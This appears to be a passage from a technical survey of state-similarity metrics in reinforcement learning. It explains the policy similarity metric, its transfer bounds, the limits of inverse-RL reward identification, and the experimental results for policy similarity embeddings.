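In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a translation must exist, without using actions or utilities. Two agents give the same probabilities to some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Suppose the observations are independent given the value of one agent's variable, and each observation alone is enough to determine that value. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example, since one can read it from any large enough part of the gas. Wentworth and Lorell prove that such a variable is a function of any hidden variable that makes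 the same observations independent in the other agent's model. They also prove that no other variable has this guarantee, because the other agent could use one of the observations as its hidden variable. Both results hold approximately if the conditions do.

A goal stated in terms of temperature could therefore survive a change of model. A goal stated in terms of the agent's position in de Blanc's corridor could not, because an agent that sees neither end could be in any of the middle cells. The two models must also match on the observations in question, and the four-cell and five-cell corridors differ in how many steps separate the two ends.

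## Comparing states by optimal behaviour: the policy similarity metric

An agent in a new state space may not need to know how much each state is worth, as long as it knows what to do there. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compare states by what an optimal agent does in them and afterwards. The states may belong to different MDPs, provided both have the same actions. The policy similarity metric (PSM) satisfies

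d∗(x, y) = D(π∗(x), π∗(y)) + γ · W_d∗( P_π∗(· | x), P_π∗(· | y) ),

where π∗(x) is the distribution of optimal actions in x, and P_π∗(· | x) is the distribution of the next state when the agent follows the optimal policy of the MDP that x belongs to. When there are finitely many actions, D is the total variation distance. The equation has the same form as Castro's on-policy metric for the optimal policy, with a difference between actions in place of the reward gap.

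This equation has exactly one solution, by the same contraction argument as for the bisimulation metric, because D, like the reward gap, doesn't depend on the candidate distance. Since D is at most 1, no distance exceeds 1/(1 − γ).

If moves are deterministic and the optimal policy always picks a single action, we can compute the PSM between two states by adding γᵗ for every step t at which their sequences of optimal actions differ. In the three-cell corridor with the reward in cell 3, the agent goes right from every cell, so all three cells are at distance zero from each other.

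### Two environments with different rewards

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the metric with two small environments. One has a start state x₀, a middle state x₁ and a terminal state x₂, and the other has matching states y₀, y₁ and y₂. In both, the optimal agent takes action a₀ at the start and a₁ in the middle. Each of these actions earns a reward of 1 in the first environment and 3 in the second. A wrong action ends the episode and earns nothing.

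With γ = 0.9, the bisimulation distance between x₀ and y₀ is 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, because the rewards differ by 2 at both steps. Between x₀ and y₁, action a₀ gives a difference of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, because only the agent in x₀ can go on earning. Action a₁ gives a difference of 3, because only the agent in y₁ earns anything. The distance is the larger of these, 3, so x₀ is closer to y₁ than to its true counterpart, y₀.

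| From x₀ to | Gap in V∗ | Bisimulation | On-policy bisimulation | PSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₀ | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| y₁ | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | at least 1 |

The PSM distance between x₀ and y₀ is zero because their optimal actions agree at every step. The bisimulation metric reverses the order whenever the larger reward is more than 1 + 1/γ (here 2.11) times the smaller one.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the bisimulation result as incorrect, which is true if the purpose is to copy actions. Someone who knows the best policy in the second environment and uses it to act in x₀, copying the action from whichever of y₀ and y₁ is closer in bisimulation distance, will choose a₁ and earn nothing instead of 1.9. But the result is right about values, because x₀'s value of 1.9 is closer to y₁'s value of 3 than to y₀'s value of 5.7. Copying actions from the first environment to the second does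 work, because in bisimulation distance y₀ is closer to x₀ than to x₁, and y₁ is closer to x₁ than to x₀.

States at PSM distance zero can differ in value by almost the maximum possible amount. Suppose one corridor gives rewards of 0, 0 and 0.01 in its three cells, and another gives 0.99, 0.99 and 1. Going right is optimal everywhere in both, so all PSM distances are zero, but corresponding cells differ in value by 9.9 out of a possible 10. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the bisimulation distance between such states can be arbitrarily close to its maximum.

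Equal values don't imply similar behaviour either. Castro gives an example of two states with the same optimal value but different optimal actions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) notes that two MDPs can have the same optimal values but no near-optimal policy in common.

### The transfer theorem

Suppose we know the optimal policy in a source MDP. In each target state y, the agent finds the source state n(y) with the smallest PSM distance from y and takes the action that is optimal there. Call this copied policy π̃, and let δ(y) be the distance from y to n(y). Agarwal and colleagues bound how much π̃ disagrees with the target's optimal policy over time:

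E[ Σ γᵗ TV( π̃(yₜ), π∗(yₜ) ) ] ≤ ((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)) · δ(y),

where y₀ = y, the later states are those that an agent following π̃ visits, and TV is total variation.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Let Bₙ(y) be the expected disagreement over the first n steps, let τ be the disagreement in y itself, and write K for (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). For one step the claim holds because τ is the first term of δ(y). For n + 1 steps,

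Bₙ₊₁(y) = τ + γ · (the average of Bₙ over the next states under π̃).

We first replace π̃ with π∗ in this average. The two policies' next-state probabilities differ by at most 2τ in total, and Bₙ never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so the replacement changes the average by at most 2τ/(1 − γ).

By the induction hypothesis, the new average is at most K times the average of δ(y′) over the next states y′ under π∗. The optimal transport plan pairs each y′ with possible next states of n(y). Since δ(y′) is the distance from y′ to its nearest source state, it can't exceed the distance to any state that the plan pairs with y′. The average of δ(y′) is therefore at most the Wasserstein distance W in the definition of δ(y). Putting the parts together gives

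Bₙ₊₁(y) ≤ τ + 2γτ/(1 − γ) + γKW = K(τ + γW) = K · δ(y).

At γ = 0.9 the constant K is 19. The total disagreement can't exceed 10, so the theorem is informative only if δ(y) is below 1/(1 + γ), or 0.53. We can improve the constant slightly. Because Bₙ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), replacing one policy with the other changes its average by at most τ/(1 − γ), half of what the proof allows. The constant then falls to 1/(1 − γ), or 10, and the bound is informative for any distance below 1.

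Agarwal and colleagues point out that no such bound is possible with the on-policy bisimulation metric. Suppose action a earns 1 and action b earns nothing in state s, the rewards are swapped in state t, and the episode ends after one action. Both states earn 1 under the optimal policy, so their on-policy distance is zero, but copying the optimal action from s to t earns nothing. The original bisimulation metric does limit the loss, as in the regret bound of Tao and colleagues, because it compares the rewards for every action.

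### From disagreement to lost value

The theorem counts disagreements, whereas a designer usually wants to know how much reward they cost. The performance difference lemma converts one into the other. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) credits it to Kakade and Langford, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) proves it in the form that we need here:

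V∗(y) − V_π̃(y) = E[ Σ γᵗ Σₐ ( π∗(a | yₜ) − π̃(a | yₜ) ) Q∗(yₜ, a) ],

where the states yₜ are again those that π̃ visits. To see why it holds, we add up γᵗ[ rₜ + γV∗(yₜ₊₁) − V∗(yₜ) ] along a path. All the values except the first cancel, which leaves the total reward minus V∗(y). The expected value of each bracket is the difference between what π̃ and π∗ would gain by choosing the next action, if the agent acted optimally afterwards.

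If R is the difference between the largest and smallest possible rewards, action values in a state differ by at most R/(1 − γ). Each inner sum is therefore at most R/(1 − γ) times the total variation between the two policies, and the transfer theorem gives

V∗(y) − V_π̃(y) ≤ R(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² · δ(y).

For R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 190 δ(y). No policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is uninformative when the distance is above about 0.05. If moves are deterministic and each policy picks a single action, a distance below that threshold means that the two sequences of optimal actions agree for at least the first 28 steps.

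This calculation is too pessimistic because it charges the agent again and again for the same loss. One wrong action can cost at most R/(1 − γ), and that amount already covers everything that goes wrong afterwards. A direct argument avoids the repetition. In state y, let the two policies draw the same action as often as possible, so that they differ with probability τ. If they differ, the loss is at most R/(1 − γ). If they agree, the loss is γ times the loss from the next state. The induction then works as before and gives

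V∗(y) − V_π̃(y) ≤ (R/(1 − γ)) · δ(y).

At γ = 0.9 this is 10 δ(y). If the optimal actions differ only at step 28, the distance is 0.052. The first bound then allows a loss of up to 9.9, and the second up to 0.52.

Even the better bound is uninformative when the nearest source state has a different optimal action, since the distance is then at least 1. The PSM counts a full disagreement even when the mistake might be harmless, for example when the right action earns 0.01 more than the wrong one and nothing else changes.

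### Ties, approximate policies and continuous actions

Ties between optimal actions can ruin a transfer even between identical MDPs, although Agarwal and colleagues say that they lose no generality by assuming that each MDP has a single optimal policy. For example, suppose both MDPs are copies of the three-cell corridor with the reward in the middle cell. Left and right are equally good from the middle, so the source policy might step left there and the target policy right.

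From the left-hand cell, the target agent's optimal actions are right, right, left, right, left and so on. The source agent's actions from its left-hand cell are right, left, right, left and so on. The two sequences agree only at the first step, so the distance is 9. From the middle cell, the source agent's actions are left, right, left, right and so on, which differ from the target's only at the first step, so the distance is 1. The middle cell is therefore the nearest match. An agent that copies the source's action from the middle cell moves left into the wall forever and earns nothing, although the optimal value of the left-hand cell is 4.74. Giving all optimal actions equal probability would avoid this failure, because the two policies would then be identical.

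In practice the optimal policy π∗ is rarely available, so one has to use an approximation π̂. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the error in d∗(x, y) is at most the PSM-style distance between following π∗ and following π̂ from x, plus the same quantity for y. They call these two terms suboptimality, but the terms measure disagreement between actions. A policy can therefore earn the maximum reward and still give badly wrong distances. In the middle-reward corridor, for example, both ways of breaking the tie are optimal, but starting from the middle they are at distance 10 from each other, the largest possible.

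For continuous actions, such as torques, D is the difference between the two policies' average actions. The transfer theorem doesn't cover this version because its proof needs D to be at least the total variation distance. If one policy always applies a torque of 0.50 and another always applies 0.51, their total variation distance is 1, but their average actions differ by only 0.01. Policies that behave differently can also have the same average action. For example, a robot that passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half has the same average direction as one that drives straight into it.

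In *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation*, Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022) identify a further problem with estimating this version from samples. The estimate draws the two next states independently, so, as with MICo, a state can be at a positive distance from itself. They fix this by using the same random numbers for both states when drawing actions and next states, so a state compared with itself produces two identical draws.

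### Where the target's optimal policy comes from

Agarwal and colleagues call the PSM "reward-agnostic", which is accurate in the sense that the distance depends on rewards only through the optimal policy. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the PSM unchanged but makes the bisimulation distances ten times as large. This doesn't mean one can compute the PSM without a reward, because the target's optimal policy depends on the target's reward.

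In the earlier example, an agent in a three-cell corridor with the reward in cell 3 discovers a fourth cell. In the old corridor it goes right from every cell, so every old cell is at the same distance from a given new cell. The table shows that distance for the two possible placements of the reward. When the reward is in new cell 3, stepping left or right from there is equally good, and the table is for an agent that steps right.

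| New cell | Reward in new cell 4 | Reward in new cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.84 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.74 |
| 4 | 0 | 5.26 |

The dynamics and the source policy are the same in both columns. Someone who hasn't decided between the two placements can't fill in the table, so by the test for circularity, the PSM can't be used to make that decision. Copying "always right" without computing a distance amounts to assuming that the reward belongs to the last cell. If it belongs to the third cell, an agent that starts in new cell 1 passes through the reward once and then stays at the wall, earning 0.81 instead of 4.26.

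Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their nearest-neighbour scheme is "not practical" because computing d∗ requires the target's optimal policy. Anyone who has that policy can follow it without using the scheme. They use the theorem to motivate training an encoder on environments whose optimal policies are known, in the hope that the encoder will also place states from new environments correctly.

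Abichandani and colleagues replace the optimal policy with the agent's own. This removes the need for a reward, but agreement between two actions then no longer shows that either is right.

Demonstrations are another possible source. An expert in the four-cell corridor might walk to the far wall and stay there, or might keep stepping in and out of cell 3. We could use either demonstration to compute the PSM for the states along the expert's path without anyone writing down a reward. We would also learn from it which placement the expert has in mind, which is the information that was missing. The metric adds nothing to this information for the states the expert visited.

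### A policy does not determine a reward

Even when the target's optimal policy is known, a PSM distance of zero doesn't justify copying a reward. With the reward in new cell 4, every old cell matches every new cell equally well. We could therefore copy the reward of old cell 3 to new cell 1, and the reward of old cell 1 to the other three. The agent would then go left, which contradicts the policy we used to compute the distances.

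One could instead drop the metric and look for a reward that explains the policy, which is the aim of inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe how much freedom this leaves. We can pick any function Ψ of the states to serve as the optimal value function. If rewards may depend on the action, the policy stays optimal as long as

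r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Ψ(s′) ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly for the optimal actions.

In the three-cell corridor, we can choose values of 10, 5 and 0 for cells 1, 2 and 3, the reverse of the original order. Going right from these cells must then earn 5.5, 5 and 0, and going left must earn less than 1, −4 and −4.5, respectively. The agent still goes right everywhere. We have less freedom if the reward can depend only on the cell, but rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1 produce the same policy as 0, 0 and 1.

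More informative behaviour doesn't remove this ambiguity. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents that receive a bonus for acting randomly. Such an agent takes every action with some probability, and these probabilities show how much it prefers one action to another. Cao and colleagues prove that for any such policy and any choice of state values, exactly one reward produces both. In the corridor, the reward consists of six numbers, one for each cell and action. The policy fixes only three independent probabilities, so the values of the three cells remain free.

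This freedom does no harm while the agent stays in the same MDP, because every candidate reward gives the same behaviour, but it matters when the dynamics change. Skalse and colleagues show that transfer can then fail badly if the reward may also depend on the next state. No agent can jump from cell 1 to cell 3 of the corridor, so behaviour there gives no information about the reward for that jump. If the new environment allows the jump, a learning method that fits the old behaviour perfectly could assign it any reward. They prove that the same problem affects every transition distribution that changes, even when the change adds no new moves.

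Watching the same expert under different conditions can reduce the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two discount factors, or under sufficiently different dynamics, determines the reward up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which the learner chooses the dynamics for the expert's next demonstration. The method first cycles through all the available dynamics to estimate the reward roughly, then requests demonstrations where they would add the most information. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

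These methods vary the dynamics but keep the set of states. Villin and colleagues also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the demonstrations determine only the weights. The features "has a wall on its right" and "is the third cell from the left" never differ in the three-cell corridor, so no number of demonstrations there can separate them, even if the way the agent moves is changed, but a demonstration in the four-cell corridor could.

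## Learning policy similarity embeddings and testing them

Since the PSM requires optimal policies, Agarwal and colleagues compute it only between training environments and train an encoder to give similar vectors to states that are close under the PSM. In a new environment, the agent feeds each image to the encoder and chooses an action from the resulting vector, without computing any distances. The transfer theorem doesn't cover this last step, which works only if the encoder gives an unfamiliar image a vector like those of familiar images that call for the same behaviour.

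### From distances to vectors

The main test is a game in which a white block moves right across the screen and has to jump over an obstacle. The agent sees only pixels and has two actions, "right" and "jump". The block clears the obstacle only if it jumps at a particular distance from the obstacle. Tasks differ in the position of the obstacle and the height of the floor.

The method first finds the optimal trajectory in each training task, then computes the PSM between states of different tasks by the usual iteration from zero. Because moves are deterministic, the PSM is the sum of γᵗ over every step t at which the optimal actions differ. Two states that are each three steps before the jump are at distance zero, wherever the obstacles are. If one is three steps before its jump and the other five, the actions differ at t = 3 and t = 5, and at γ = 0.99 the distance is 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ = 1.92.

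Next, the method converts each distance into a similarity between 0 and 1, Γ(x, y) = e^(−d(x, y)/β). In the jumping task, β is 0.01, while the smallest positive distance between states in these 57-state trajectories is about 0.57. So although the formula allows values in between, the similarity is 1 at distance zero and practically 0 otherwise.

For each state y of one trajectory, the method then picks the most similar state x̃ of the other. These two form a positive pair, and y forms negative pairs with all the other states x of that trajectory. If s is the cosine similarity between two states' vectors, the loss for y is

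−log [ Γ(x̃, y) e^(λs(x̃, y)) / ( Γ(x̃, y) e^(λs(x̃, y)) + Σ (1 − Γ(x, y)) e^(λs(x, y)) ) ],

with the sum running over the negative pairs and λ a constant. Minimising this contrastive loss pulls the vectors of the positive pair together and pushes those of the negative pairs apart. The factor 1 − Γ removes the push for states that also resemble y. After the jump, for example, the agent only goes right, so all later states are at distance zero from one another and the loss doesn't separate them.

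The factor Γ(x̃, y) strengthens the pull when even the best match is poor. The pull has strength λ(1 − p), where p is the fraction inside the logarithm, and a poorer match has a smaller Γ, which makes p smaller. Suppose y is 30 steps before its jump and the other trajectory has at most 20 steps before its own. The state nearest to y is then one after the jump, at distance 0.74, and the loss pulls the two together at least as hard as it would pull a perfect match. Going right is the correct action in both states, so this may do little harm here.

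The agent trains on this loss and its ordinary objective at the same time. In the jumping task, the ordinary objective is to imitate the optimal actions, and the policy is a linear function of the encoder's output. The procedure works with any state distance, so Agarwal and colleagues give it a general name, contrastive metric embeddings. When the distance is the PSM, they call the learned embeddings policy similarity embeddings (PSEs).

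### The jumping task

The 26 obstacle positions and 11 floor heights give 286 tasks. Agarwal and colleagues trained the agent on 18 of them and tested it on the other 268. In the "wide" grid, the training tasks are spread out and most test tasks lie between them. In the "narrow" grid, the training tasks are close together, so the agent has to extrapolate. In a third grid, the training tasks are chosen at random.

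The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over 100 runs. RandConv augments the data by passing images through random filters, which changes their colours. On-policy bisimulation here means Castro's metric for the optimal policy.

| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and weight penalty | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Bisimulation transfer | 17.9 | 17.9 | 30.9 |
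| PSEs | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| RandConv | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| RandConv and on-policy bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| RandConv and PSEs | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

Adding PSEs to augmentation improved performance on all three grids, by 36 percentage points on the wide one. Without augmentation, PSEs did no better on the narrow grid than ordinary methods against overfitting. Bisimulation transfer, the policy-copying scheme of Castro and Precup, solved nearly twice as many tasks there, but unlike PSEs, it was given the rewards and dynamics of every test task. Even with augmentation, the tasks PSEs solved on the narrow grid were mostly close to the training tasks. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the poor extrapolation of neural networks, which a better distance between training states would not necessarily fix.

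The wide-grid scores may be slightly too high. The experimenters tuned each method's settings on 54 unseen tasks adjacent to the training tasks, and these must be among the test tasks, since the 18 training and 268 test tasks make up all 286. But they kept the same settings for the other two grids, and PSEs with augmentation scored highest there too.

### Separating the metric from the loss

PSEs differ from earlier bisimulation encoders in both the distance and the training loss. To separate the effects of the two changes, Agarwal and colleagues trained all four combinations of distance and loss on the wide grid with RandConv. They compared the contrastive loss with a squared loss like DBC's, which pushes distances between vectors toward the metric.

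| Distance | Squared loss | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy bisimulation | 41.4 | 23.1 |
| PSM | 17.5 | 87.0 |

Comparing the two rows shows that the PSM, the reward-free distance, does far better than bisimulation with the contrastive loss but far worse with the squared loss. Comparing the two columns shows that using the contrastive loss instead of the squared one helps the PSM and harms bisimulation. Three of the four combinations did worse than RandConv without a distance, which solved 50.7%.

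The 41.4% is hard to interpret because the metric may have had little influence on the encoder. Tuning gave the metric's loss a weight of one millionth in that case, compared with 0.1 for the PSM with the same loss. Bisimulation distances are large in this game, which explains part of the difference in weight.

The contrastive loss harmed bisimulation because of the game's reward structure. The agent earns 1 at every step and 100 for reaching the right-hand edge. Along an optimal trajectory, future rewards therefore depend only on how far the agent has come, so the on-policy metric assigns distance zero to two states that are equally far from the start. These states have the same value, but the agent may have to jump in one and go right in the other. A loss that strictly enforces these matches trains the encoder to discard the information needed to choose the right action.

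This advantage of the PSM depends on the game's reward function. If the agent received a reward of 1 when it jumped and 0 otherwise, the reward gap between two optimal trajectories would equal the gap between their actions at every step, so the on-policy metric and the PSM would be identical. The experiment therefore supports comparing actions only in tasks where the right action can't be inferred from the rewards along the optimal path.

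### Imperfect policies and coloured obstacles

In another test, Agarwal and colleagues computed the PSM from policies that choose the wrong action with probability ε. The agent still imitated the optimal actions, so the wrong actions affected only the distances. Performance stayed close to its original level up to ε = 0.4 and fell only at 0.5, where the policy is random.

This is less surprising given that the total variation between a policy that prefers to jump and one that prefers to go right is 1 − 2ε, which is still 0.2 at ε = 0.4. It reaches zero only at ε = 0.5, where the distances contain no information. Errors that are the same in every state shrink the distances without necessarily changing which states are closest. A learned policy that is wrong in particular states could do more damage, but this test doesn't cover such errors.

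A second variation used coloured obstacles. The agent had to jump over red ones and run into green ones, and it trained on 18 tasks of each colour. All methods solved at least 99.6% of the green test tasks. On the red ones, RandConv solved 6.2%, dropout with a weight penalty 19.5%, RandConv with PSEs 29.8% and PSEs alone 37.9%. RandConv changes colours at random, which trains the agent to ignore them, but here the agent needs colour to tell the two tasks apart.

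The agent can't change an obstacle's colour, just as the driver in the earlier example can't change the traffic light. The PSM still separates red from green because the optimal actions differ. But those actions come from policies that already reflect the reward, so the result doesn't show how to find out what a colour means when no one has specified it.

### Distracting features and backgrounds

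Agarwal and colleagues also tested the PSM on a linear control problem whose observations include 500 to 10,000 irrelevant features. These features predict the right action in the two training environments but change in new ones. Training the policy to give the same vector to observations whose PSM distance is nearly zero reduced the error in cost to 0.03 or less, compared with about 25 to 33 for three competing methods.

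This test used a squared loss, so the contrastive loss does not explain the method's success. However, both training environments have the same hidden states and dynamics, and the PSM is zero exactly when two observations show the same hidden state. The PSM therefore identified which observations to match, information that the competing methods lacked. None of those methods used a reward-based distance, which might have given the same matches.

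The last experiment used six robot control tasks with videos playing in the background. Two videos were used for training and 30 for testing. The basic agent was DrQ, a version of SAC that trains on randomly cropped images. No optimal policies were available, so the experimenters used policies that DrQ had learned in 500,000 steps. Adding PSEs raised the walking score from 549 to 789 and the pole swing-up score from 582 to 749. To check whether the extra training explained the gain, they also started both agents from the pretrained policies. The agent with PSEs still scored higher on all six tasks, by 19 to 120 points.

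The distances come from running the same sequences of actions with each of the two training videos as the background. Frames at the same step then have the same actions ahead of them, so their PSM distance is zero. They also have the same rewards ahead, because the background changes neither the actions nor the rewards. The improvement is evidence for training an encoder on matched frames, but it can't show that matching by actions is better than matching by rewards.

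### Replications and later work

Bertran and colleagues made that comparison in 2022. They used the same kind of background videos, added a moving camera and trained for two million steps. Their entangled versions of both distances use the shared random numbers described earlier to correct the sampling bias. The table gives the average score across the six tasks for a large and a small network.

| Method | Large network | Small network |
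|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 289 | 279 |
| DrQ and DBC | 196 | 239 |
| DrQ and entangled reward distance | 447 | 390 |
| DrQ and PSEs | 397 | 390 |
| DrQ and entangled policy distance | 420 | 403 |

Before the correction, the policy-based method performed much better than DBC. Bertran and colleagues note that the two kinds of distance performed about equally well afterwards. Much of the PSM's lead in this setting therefore seems to have come from errors in estimating the reward-based distance. This doesn't contradict the jumping task result, because there the two distances match different states even when computed exactly.

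The study also tested DrQ with PSEs without camera movement, a setup close to the original experiment. It scored 348 at swinging up the pole and 411 at walking, compared with 749 and 789 reported by Agarwal and colleagues. On the running task the scores were nearly equal, at 305 and 308. The lower scores suggest that the original result depends on the implementation, but they don't refute it, because the two studies used different networks and training settings.

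PSEs need good policies before the encoder can learn, which is a practical drawback. *Cross-Trajectory Representation Learning for Zero-Shot Generalization in RL* (Mazoure, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. Its method, CTRL, groups the agent's own recent trajectories into clusters and trains the encoder to predict the representation of one trajectory from that of another in a neighbouring cluster. Mazoure and colleagues report that CTRL generalises better than plain reinforcement learning or other unsupervised methods on Procgen, a set of video games with varying levels. The encoder receives no reward signal directly, but they point out that the reward still influences it because the trajectories come from a policy trained on the reward.

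*Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also builds on the PSM. It objects that the PSM trains vectors to match a one-step distance, and bases its method on sequences of actions instead.

Other work has confirmed that policy-based similarity is unsuited to estimating values. In *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Pavse and Hanna (2023) aim to estimate a policy's expected return using data collected with other policies. In a grid of nine cells, the groups of state-action pairs at PSM distance zero did not match the groups of pairs with equal action values.

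Pavse and Hanna therefore put the reward gap back into the distance and compare future state-action pairs under the policy they want to evaluate. In the grid, the resulting groups matched the action values exactly. Encoders trained with this distance reduced the error of a standard estimator on eight of nine larger datasets from simulated robots. The exception was one of the datasets recorded by a random policy. Rewards vary little in these datasets, and Pavse and Hanna warn that the vectors may collapse.

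Policy-based similarity now seems to be a small branch of research on state distances. In their 2025 survey, Echchahed and Castro list the PSM, which Castro co-invented, among metrics related to bisimulation and credit it with better generalisation across tasks. They warn that any distance based on an agent's policy keeps changing while the agent learns, which would also affect a PSM computed from policies still being learned.

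The large comparison by Luo and colleagues mentions PSEs but tests only reward-based distances, so it does not show whether PSEs would improve an agent that already predicts its next vector and normalises its features. Recent work on policy transfer by Tao and colleagues and on exploration by Liang and colleagues also uses reward gaps. A 2026 comparison of language-model agents by Abichandani and colleagues uses differences between actions, but it measures whether an agent behaves consistently, not whether its behaviour suits a new environment.
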